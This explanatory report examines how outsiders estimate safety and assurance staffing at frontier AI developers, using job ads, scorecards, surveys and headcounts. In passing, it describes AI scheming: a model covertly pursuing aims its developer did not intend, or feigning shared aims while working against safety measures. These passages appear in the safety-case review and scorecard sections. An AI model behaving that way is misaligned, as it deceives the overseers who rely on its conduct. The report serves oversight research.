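# Estimating Safety and Assurance Staffing at Frontier AI Developers from Public Evidence

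## What counts as assurance staff, and why outsiders try to count them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. All of them employ people to make their models safer. Some of those people do assurance work, the narrower task of finding out whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use and recording the evidence. Assurance work covers evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail), risk reports, safety cases and internal audit. Capabilities work is research and engineering to make models more capable.

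Outsiders want to know how much skilled labour goes into assurance, and whether it grows as fast as the capabilities work whose products it checks. Few developers publish the figures. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked developers roughly how many technical staff each of their safety teams had. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Outsiders have to estimate those companies' numbers from sources such as job advertisements, professional profiles and papers, and the estimates depend a good deal on whom they include.

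### Writers and challengers

The most formal product of assurance work is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI borrows the practice from safety-critical industries. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer should write the safety case, an internal or external reviewer should examine it, and it should then go to decision-makers such as the board or a regulator.

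Buhl and colleagues want different parts of a company to create, review and stress-test its safety cases, because safety cases in other industries suffered from errors and confirmation bias when reviewers were not up to the job. They suggest the Three Lines Model, a scheme from corporate risk management that separates those who take a risk from those who oversee it and from internal audit. An ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team, but its members have less time and less hands-on experience with the models. A headcount does not measure these differences. A company with forty people writing safety cases and none reviewing them has as many assurance staff as one with thirty writers and ten reviewers, but much weaker assurance.

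OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives an idea of one developer's routine workload. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, staff evaluate models before deployment and document why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would make that justification no longer hold. Every six months they decide whether the reports on the most capable models need an update, and at least once a year they assess the framework itself. The heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security, compliance and legal can propose changes to it. OpenAI gives no headcount for any of these functions.

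*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) estimates the staff time that went into challenging one safety case. Google DeepMind had published the case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. A headcount would have recorded six people, but the reviewers put the total at roughly four person-months, or about 1.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) for the period. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it. Six people working one day in five come to 1.2 FTE and 3.6 person-months, so the reviewers rounded up.

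That work produced substantive objections. Google DeepMind argued on the assumption that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. The reviewers countered with accidents that involved no concealment. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Only the CrowdStrike accident exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but one is enough to cast doubt on the assumption. The reviewers also found that the safety case never defined "severe harm", and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy.

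If a developer releases three models a year and argues that each is safe in four areas of risk, reviewing all twelve arguments at four person-months each takes 48 person-months, the full-time work of four people. The true figure is probably higher, since these reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and no access to unpublished engineering documents, which a thorough internal reviewer would have to read. Even if each review took several times as much work, the people who challenge safety cases could be a small group inside a safety department of hundreds, and their number could double or fall to zero without much effect on the department's total.

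### Six groups under one heading

In published counts, "safety staff" means everyone the source counts as working on safety. Sources draw from at least six groups, which partly overlap.

| Group | Typical work | Is it assurance work? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Methods to make models pursue the intended aims; tools to read what happens inside them | Only where the results serve as evidence about a particular model |
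| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Yes |
| Safeguards and abuse enforcement | Filters, monitoring, action against abusive accounts | In part: tests of whether the filters hold |
| Information security | Protection of model weights and internal systems against theft and intrusion | In part: penetration tests and security audits |
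| Policy | Usage rules, relations with governments | Rarely |
| Assurance proper | Risk reports, safety cases, independent review, internal audit | Yes |

Whether a job counts as safety work depends on the definition, as the example of an engineer who builds misuse classifiers shows. These classifiers are models that scan conversations for attempts to put an AI system to harmful use. In its advertisement for an *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards*, Anthropic describes a job developing such classifiers, building monitoring for harms that spread over several exchanges, and researching automated red-teaming. Anthropic adds that the work feeds into its commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In another version of the advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*, the company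 lists the job under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" and describes the work partly as enforcing its terms of service. Someone who reads only the text about the Responsible Scaling Policy will probably count the engineer as safety staff, while someone who reads only the text about terms of service may classify the job as content moderation and leave it out.

The Future of Life Institute's survey question implies yet another definition of who counts. The Institute asks companies about teams that focus primarily on technical AI safety research, which would seem to exclude an engineer working on a product. Yet it also asks them to separate "immediate product safety", such as safety classifiers, from forward-looking research, such as interpretability. Anthropic listed its safeguards work in reply, alongside alignment science and interpretability. Z.ai's "10+" refers to a team that works on immediate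 product safety, so it isn't comparable to a count of alignment researchers at another company.

Under a strict definition of assurance, the engineer counts only in part, because measuring how often attackers get past a new classifier produces evidence, while building the classifier adds a protection. If the measuring takes one day in five, the engineer supplies 0.2 FTE of assurance work. The institute told companies to count each person once, by primary team. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but a count of assurance staff under that rule would leave out the engineer's 0.2 FTE. A safeguards team of fifty such engineers could therefore be correctly counted as fifty safety staff, ten FTE of assurance work, or no assurance staff, depending on the rule.

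Anthropic has made a related complaint. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reported an estimate of safety staffing that works out at about 3.4% of staff across four developers. In the fuller text, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Anthropic replied that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function". That is a fair point about people like the classifier engineer, because a count by department misses anyone who does safety work elsewhere. But Anthropic offered no figure of its own, and broadening the definition of safety work makes a count less informative about who checks the models.

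### The choice of denominator

To compare companies of different sizes, analysts usually report a safety share, which is safety staff divided by a stated total, such as all staff or research staff. They compute the same kind of share for advertised jobs and papers, and each share depends as much on the total as on the safety count.

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 work on safety, 300 on capabilities research and 600 on everything else. The table tracks its staffing through two changes that don't affect the safety team.

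| | Safety | Capabilities | Other | Safety share of all staff | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 300 | 600 | 10% | 1 to 3 |
| Other work doubles | 100 | 300 | 1,200 | 6.25% | 1 to 3 |
| Instead, capabilities doubles and other work halves | 100 | 600 | 300 | 10% | 1 to 6 |

When other work grows to 1,200 staff, the safety share of all staff falls from 10% to 6.25%, although the ratio of safety staff to capabilities researchers is unchanged. A headline could truthfully report that the company now devotes a smaller share of its workforce to safety. Something close to this has been happening. Epoch AI found that sales and related posts rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI in about a year. The last row is more worrying because the safety share of all staff stays at 10% while the number of capabilities researchers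 per safety employee doubles.

The ratio of assurance staff to capabilities staff is a better measure of whether assurance is keeping pace than the ratio to total headcount, but it is much harder to obtain. The press often reports total headcount, but to count capabilities researchers, an outsider has to classify engineers with vague titles, and faces the same problems as with the classifier engineer. The ratio also doesn't show how much assurance is enough. The amount of assurance work depends on how many models a company releases and how many risks each one carries, so a developer that doubles its research staff without releasing more models may not need twice as many reviewers.

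### Proxies, and two tests for them

Outsiders cannot directly observe how much assurance work a developer does, so every estimate relies on a proxy, something observable that stands in for that amount. Proxies differ in quality. The Future of Life Institute calls companies' stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for their actual safety practice, because leaders' reassuring public messages at several developers did not match their commercial conduct or their stance on legislation.

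Some proxies measure a stock, the number of people employed on a given date, and others measure a flow, the number who join or leave over a period. Job advertisements are a flow measure, and the mix of people being hired can differ greatly from the mix already employed. Suppose the imaginary developer, at its original size, advertises 50 posts, 10 of them in safety. The safety share of advertised jobs is 20%, double the share of existing staff. If the company fills every post and nobody leaves, it will have 110 safety staff out of 1,050, or about 10.5%. An analyst who took 20% as the safety share of the workforce would overstate it by almost a factor of two, though they would be right that the share was rising.

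The inputs to assurance are people, money and computing power, and the outputs are evaluations, risk reports and papers. Outputs are easier to find because companies publish some of them, but the number published depends on how productive the staff are and what the company chooses to release, as well as on headcount. A team with better tools can write twice as many reports without adding staff, and an outsider counting publications would miss a team whose employer had stopped publishing.

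Any such estimate needs to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if a second person using the same sources and rules would arrive at the same number, and valid if that number tracks assurance work.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which measures the share of developers' publications that deal with safety, has good reliability but doubtful validity. Others can repeat the analysis because its author released the code, but in the version on the forum LessWrong he describes the measurement as accurate and its connection to the underlying quantity as dubious. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts people across the whole field, is less reliable because another careful person could easily have made different guesses and drawn up a different list. For organisations outside technical research, its author guessed what fraction of each one's staff worked on AI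 safety, and he conceded that some guesses might be too high. A commenter also questioned why he had included Google DeepMind in his categories but left out Anthropic and OpenAI.

The validity of a count also depends on how someone uses it. A count that misses a third of a company's safety staff every year understates the total but still gives the right growth rate. Changes of label can change the share that is missed. If a developer moves its classifier engineers from a trust-and-safety department to one with "safeguards research" in its name, someone who counts by department will record a jump in safety staff even if the company hired nobody that year.

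## What the three scorecards measure

Three scorecards rate how frontier developers handle safety. None awards points for headcount, so a high score does not by itself show that a company has a large safety staff. AI Lab Watch, a website run by one man, rates what companies do and publish. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates the text of companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade a much wider range of evidence, and it is the only one of the three that asks companies how many safety researchers they employ.

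### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch (2025), worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and his criteria reflect that worry. He lists actions that companies could take to improve safety, collects public information on whether each company takes them, and scores the companies as percentages in seven weighted categories. The table gives his weights and his July 2025 scores for the five companies that appear on all three scorecards. He also gave Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%.

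| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
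| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against the developer's safety measures. Extreme security means protecting a model's weights and code even against the most capable state hackers.

The overall score is the weighted sum of the category scores. "Boosting safety research" has a weight of only 14%, but it contributes 9.5 of Anthropic's 27 points and nearly 4 of Meta's 5. It is also the category most closely related to staffing. Stein-Perlman gives credit for safety research on extreme risks, for publishing it so that other companies can use it, and for helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models. All of this takes people, but he scores what they produce, so a company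 with fifty safety researchers who published nothing and mentored nobody would score low in this category. xAI's 0% could mean that it had no safety researchers, or that it had some but kept their work internal.

Risk assessment, the most heavily weighted category, covers much of assurance work. Stein-Perlman wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities and to run uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks. Anthropic scored 44% and OpenAI 32%, which suggests that Anthropic ran better tests or reported them more fully. The gap isn't evidence that Anthropic had a third more people running tests.

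His weighting method would also give staff numbers little or no weight. He weighted criteria by their importance for safety and by how much signal they provide, and he notes that some important variables are hard to measure. Staff numbers may well be important, but they give outsiders little signal because so few companies publish them.

On the site, Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgment calls and says that he endorses the words more than the numbers. In a forum post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another commenter asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. It is probably best understood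 as the share of available credit that one well-informed person would award, which is useful for finding a company's weak spots but can't be converted into people or money.

The percentages also do not form a time series. Stein-Perlman announced in *i made a new safety scorecard* that he had redone the content from scratch, so a company's score may differ from its score on his older scorecard just because the criteria changed. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site on September 15, 2025, so his scores do not reflect anything companies have done in 2026.

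### SaferAI's ratings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

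A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for a decent account with important gaps. The higher possible scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI helped write, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

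These ratings are easier to check than Stein-Perlman's because Stelling and colleagues published the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, more than 100,000 words in all. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. The detail also exposes errors. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 51% overall and 28% for risk analysis. OpenAI alone scored 28% for risk analysis, although G42 scored 90% to its 10% on one of the risk analysis criteria. A company combining the best of both must score higher than OpenAI did, so the 28% is too low and the 51% probably is as well.

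Two of the governance criteria come closest to measuring staffing. One concerns an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk. The median score on it was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. The other concerns internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on it, which on the published scale means their frameworks did not mention internal audit. A company with this score may still have auditors, since large listed companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have large audit departments for other purposes, whatever their frameworks say.

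A developer's score may not reflect its staffing. Suppose one developer employs twenty people to audit its safety work but doesn't mention them in its framework. It scores 0% on internal audit. Another developer's framework describes in detail who conducts audits, how often and to whom they report. That developer might score 75% or 90%, even if only one person does this work, one day a week. If the first developer dismissed its auditors or the second hired fifty more, neither score would change until the developer revised its framework.

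The scoring rules also let companies substitute outside help for their own staff. A framework that describes no robust internal evaluation can still receive the full score on evaluation if the company obtains robust evaluations from third parties. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge how well a company manages risk, since outsiders may be better placed to find fault. But it means a company could receive full marks for evaluation without employing any evaluators.

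Promises about workload raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic received 100% for stating how often it evaluates its models, because it set both a time interval and an increase in computing power that triggers new tests. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10% overall but 90% on this criterion, because it promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Naver would receive the same score whether one engineer kept that promise with an automated set of tests or a team of thirty designed new experiments each time, even though the tests would be very different.

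Companies also earn points for detail. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, with a description of nearly three pages that named specific encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had implemented appropriate standards, and scored 0%. Amazon's description is some evidence that it has competent security staff, since somebody had to know what to write, but it is weaker evidence of how many of them work on protecting AI models.

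Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices but sparse documentation, and overrate those that make detailed promises but follow through poorly. Their example of the latter is xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. They also note that a company could score well for commissioning audits and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence.

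The scale blurs this distinction. Its description of a 75% score includes the phrase "Implementation appears thorough", yet the raters had only the framework in front of them. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier round of the ratings, accordingly said that 100% meant exemplary implementation, though in practice it means an exemplary description.

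Companies' own accounts of how fully they have implemented their frameworks rank them differently from SaferAI's scores. In the 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind claimed full implementation, Anthropic and Meta claimed substantial implementation, and OpenAI described implementation as in progress. Google DeepMind therefore made the strongest claim despite having the lowest SaferAI score of the four, 13 points below OpenAI, which made the weakest claim. The comparison is rough, because Google was referring to a recently published version of its framework and nobody outside the companies has verified any of the answers. Fully implementing a modest framework may take fewer people than implementing half of an ambitious one, and neither document shows how many people are doing the work.

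SaferAI limited its ratings to frameworks after an earlier round that also included model cards and research papers. Companies differ so much in how much they publish that including these risked favouring the larger ones. The researchers also could not tell whether a practice described in an old paper was still going on. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but it was unclear to Stelling and colleagues whether this was a lasting practice or an experiment that had ended. Rating only formal commitments made the ratings more consistent, but it left out most of the evidence of safety staff's work.

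That choice explains why Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, whereas Stein-Perlman put Google far ahead. Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Google relied more on discretionary wording, and it gained nothing from its published safety research. The ratings also go out of date quickly. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not its February 2026 replacement. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

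### The Future of Life Institute's index

The institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence for each indicator up to June 3, 2026, including company policies, research papers, test results and press reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey.

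Seven experts then graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain, judged against an absolute standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

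| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 17% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 5% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 3% | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

The other four companies in the institute's index were Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). All three scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last among the five companies in the table, but the gaps between companies differ widely from one scorecard to another. Anthropic's score is more than five times Meta's on AI Lab Watch, twice Meta's in the institute's index and 1.6 times Meta's in SaferAI's ratings. Using scores as a stand-in for relative staffing would require choosing one of these ratios, and there is no good reason to pick any of them.

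The agreement on first and last place is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorecards share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses evidence that SaferAI supplied, though the institute's own reviewers do the grading. For technical safety research, it uses Stein-Perlman's list of publications and adds newer papers and companies he did not cover. If that list missed a team's work, both his scorecard and the institute's could undervalue the team.

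None of the 37 indicators measures headcount. The closest is "Technical AI Safety Research", which tracks whether companies publish research relevant to extreme risks. It is one of four indicators under existential safety. If reviewers weighted those four equally, it would account for a quarter of one of the six domains, or about 4% of the overall grade. Another indicator in the same domain covers support for outside researchers, including funding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), the evidence sheet from an earlier edition, lists a $10 million grant programme that OpenAI announced in 2023. The entries for xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) read "None found".

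Staffing could still influence a grade, because reviewers may consider whatever they find persuasive in the evidence. The effect would usually be tiny. Suppose four reviewers grade existential safety, and one of them gives a company a D instead of a C because it has so few people in that area. The company's score for the domain falls by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, compared with a gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders could not tell that staffing had affected the score.

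### The survey question on safety researchers

The institute's question about the size of technical safety teams is the most direct measure of staffing in the three scorecards. It covers only researchers and research engineers. The institute's examples of technical safety research include dangerous-capability evaluations and risk modelling, so the question covers some assurance work. It excludes internal auditors, lawyers and compliance staff, even if they spend all their time checking whether models are safe to release. Complete answers would therefore give a good count of safety researchers but only a partial count of assurance staff.

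Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that five of the nine companies completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The five that did had this to say about their teams, according to the Future of Life Institute:

| Company | Teams or areas of work it named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects, among them preparedness, interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations | No number |
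| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No number |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
| Google DeepMind | No answer in the published table | No number |

Google DeepMind's answer may be missing because of a layout error. In the row above, Google's comments on its Gemini model appear under both OpenAI's name and Google's, so that part of the table contains at least one mistake. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Google refused to answer.

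The names show that OpenAI has distinct work on evaluating dangerous capabilities and on evaluating alignment, and they give someone searching professional profiles a list of teams to look for. But they don't give a total, because OpenAI's eight entries mix subteams with projects, and the same people may work on several of them. If each entry had between 5 and 30 people of its own, the total would be between 40 and 240. Even Z.ai's answer is only a lower bound, and we can't calculate a safety share from it without a total for its research staff.

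Companies gain a small advantage by returning the survey, whatever their answers contain, because one of the 37 indicators, survey engagement, records which companies completed and submitted it. As the institute describes this indicator, a company that lists its teams without headcounts gets the same credit as one that gives an exact count for each. Companies therefore have a reason to take part but very little reason to include headcounts. The institute keeps its survey largely the same from one edition to the next, so headcounts would soon form a series showing growth or decline. Without them, a reader who compares two lists of team names can see that a company has created or renamed a team, but not whether it has hired anyone.

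xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one. Its overall grade fell from D to F, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it build a substantial safety team, because it had found no evidence of a meaningful one. This is the index's plainest statement about any company's staffing, and it appears as a recommendation rather than under an indicator. How much it should count for depends on how likely a real team would be to leave public traces. Safety researchers normally publish papers, appear as authors of model cards or advertise for colleagues, so finding nothing is some evidence that the team is very small. Insiders' accounts of the company's staffing bear on the question more directly.

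The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting model weights, so the index looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead. Similarly, when the number of researchers at a company is missing, reviewers can look at the research it produces.

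### Practices or people

There is a good case for rating practices and leaving out staff numbers. The public needs to know whether a company tests its models properly and acts on the results, and a large department guarantees neither. OpenAI, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. No headcount could have revealed that weakness, and hiring more evaluators would not fix it unless the tests were also moved earlier.

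Headcounts also miss work that a company pays outside organisations to do. Meta named eight outside organisations that had helped test its model or assess its risks, including Apollo Research, which looked for signs of deception and loss of control, and Irregular, which evaluated cybersecurity. A company that did all of this with its own employees would have a higher safety headcount than Meta but not necessarily better evidence. As automated testing improves, the same number of people can run more tests, so counts of evaluators are harder to compare from one year to the next.

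Ratings of practices are also more useful to the companies. If SaferAI finds that a framework doesn't mention internal audit, the company knows what to add and can copy a competitor's better wording. Telling a company to employ more people is less helpful unless it has some idea of what those people should do. Written commitments have also gained legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. That should make promises a somewhat more reliable guide to conduct than when companies could drop them without penalty.

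But practices are a poor guide to whether assurance is keeping pace with capabilities. A developer with ten evaluators and two releases a year can spend five person-years on each model. If it moves to six releases a year with the same staff, each model gets about 1.7 person-years. Its framework can stay the same, and every release can still come with a report covering the same risks, so its score might not change on any of the three scorecards. The first work to suffer is work that readers of a report can't easily see, such as following up an odd result or trying harder to get a model to reveal a dangerous ability. The number of staff per release would show the strain early.

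Scores can also change without any change in staffing. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators and a reviewer in its latest edition, and reviewers may become stricter as models grow more capable. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C could have happened whether its safety staff grew, shrank or stayed the same.

The scorecards are right to prefer evidence of practices, above all those that leave a published test report, when judging whether a company's safeguards deserve confidence. To track the growth of assurance work, they also need at least one measure of effort. The survey's question on full-time equivalents is a sensible start, but a better one would ask how many person-days went into evaluating the latest model, and how many of those days were worked by people who had not built it. The answer would include auditors and outside testers, leave out researchers whose work had no bearing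 on the release, and reveal less about a company's overall staffing than the current question, which most companies have declined to answer.

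## Staff counts compiled by outsiders

If developers won't say how many people work on safety, an outsider can try to find those people one by one. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, did this for the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson and found 373 people working on safety at four companies. Stephen McAleese, who has published two counts of the whole AI safety field, instead estimated a number for each organisation. His 2025 estimates were 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

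### Where the names come from

For his first count, in 2022, McAleese ranked his sources by how much he trusted them. Web pages that list an organisation's researchers came first, then people who worked there, then publications and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's estimates of company size. He gave a low, a central and a high estimate for each organisation.

Anyone can check a staff page, but it may list people who barely work there. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, listed 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, many of whom worked at other organisations. After readers objected, McAleese cut his central estimate for the centre from ten to five and then to four, and his high estimate from 70 to 10. In 2025 he put the centre at 25 FTE. Someone who worked there replied that it covered a broad range of ethics and humanities topics,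 and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 dealt with the governance of very advanced AI. By that estimate, the centre's relevant staff grew from about four to six in three years, and the rest of the apparent sixfold increase came from counting more kinds of work.

Frontier developers don't publish full lists of their safety researchers, so this source is mostly unavailable for them. Current and former employees can fill some of the gap. For example, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Insiders know their own teams better than other teams, and each uses their own definition of safety work. Their corrections can still be large. McAleese originally put the 2022 figures for OpenAI and DeepMind at five people each, then doubled both after publication.

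Author lists include people missing from staff pages, but using them can lead to counting people twice. For his first count, McAleese used the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post technical work on AI safety. A reader checked the year's top posts and found that four or five of the leading authors were already in the table under their employers. McAleese then checked every author from the previous six months by hand and found about 80 who did not belong to any of the organisations he had listed.

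The result also depends on how far back the search goes. McAleese found that posts on the forum roughly followed Lotka's law, an observation about scientific publishing that the number of people who have published *X* items is about *C*/*Xⁿ*, where *C* is the number who have published one and *n* is a constant. For a six-month period, he estimated *C* at 80 and *n* at 2.3, which implies about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. Most authors therefore posted only once in those six months, and a search covering three months would have missed many of them. Someone who spends the year testing unreleased models may never appear.

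For the big developers in 2025, McAleese estimated staff counts partly by judging how many people a company's stated research agenda and published output would require. Ten papers could be the work of ten people or of fifty, and an outsider has little evidence to tell which.

LinkedIn covers more people than any of these, but it shows only how they describe themselves. An engineer whose profile reads "member of technical staff" could be training models or red-teaming them. Profiles also go out of date when people change teams or leave. McAleese put LinkedIn last in his ranking, and it was one of the main sources for the Glass.ai count.

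### The Glass.ai count

Olson went to Glass.ai after the developers declined to give her figures. According to her column in Mint, the firm crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from sending users into psychosis. This definition is much broader than alignment research and includes security staff.

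The firm also used broad criteria, counting people with generic titles who might work on safety, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, in which a company pays people for reporting flaws in its systems. Most bug bounty participants are not employees, and few do it full-time. Olson nevertheless describes all 373 people as working full time on safety and compares them with a total of more than 11,000 employees. Some of the 373 may not be included in that total, which makes the share of 3.4% less exact than it looks.

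The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, 119, which leaves 254 for the other three companies combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, gives the company's total headcount in early February, six weeks before the count appeared, so the 119 can be converted to a rough share of its staff.

| | Safety staff found by Glass.ai | All employees | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
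| Anthropic | 119 | about 2,000 | 6% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together | 254 | about 9,000 | 2.8% |
| All four | 373 | about 11,000 | 3.4% |

Anthropic's share is about twice that of the other three combined. Part of the difference could come from how its employees describe themselves. A company that presents itself as focused on safety probably has more staff who put "safety" on their profiles, and a crawler will find them more easily than people at other companies who do the same job under a different title.

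The total of 11,000 looks about right. Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart *OpenAI*, last updated in July, put the company at roughly 4,500 employees, and Olson put Google DeepMind at about 4,000. Adding Anthropic's 2,000 makes 10,500, so xAI would need to have only about 500 for the total to reach 11,000.

The 3.4% safety share won't stay accurate for long. In March, Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees during 2026. If it did and the other three companies stayed the same size, the four would have about 14,500 staff. They would need to add nearly 120 safety staff to keep the share at 3.4%, and with no additions it would fall to 2.6%. Palazzolo's July figure for OpenAI was still 4,500, so either the company had barely grown since March or one of the two figures was out of date.

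Second-hand accounts of the column have added numbers that are not in it. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary, gives about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These figures cannot reliably be subtracted from 254 to get a count of about 50 for Google DeepMind, because Mentat names no source for either, describes the xAI figure only as "reported", and may be using definitions quite unlike Glass.ai's. The summary also calls the counting method undisclosed, although Olson names the firm and describes its search.

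### How far the count could be wrong

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but declined to offer others. Anthropic said 119 was a material underestimate of the number of its employees whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI replied that its safety teams were large and growing. xAI did not respond. The companies know the true figures and would gain from publishing them if they were impressive, so their refusal is weak evidence that they are not. But the companies may want to keep staffing details from competitors, and Olson accepted that the analysis probably missed relevant people at every firm.

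Two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. Glass.ai will have missed some safety staff and included some people who should not be there. If *p* is the proportion of the people on the list who belong on it, and *r* is the proportion of real safety staff whom the search found, then

true number = number on the list × *p* / *r*

If three-quarters of the 119 people counted at Anthropic work on safety, and the search found half of all the safety staff there, the true number would be 119 × 0.75 / 0.5, or about 179. If the search found nine in ten instead, it would be about 99. Olson does not estimate either proportion.

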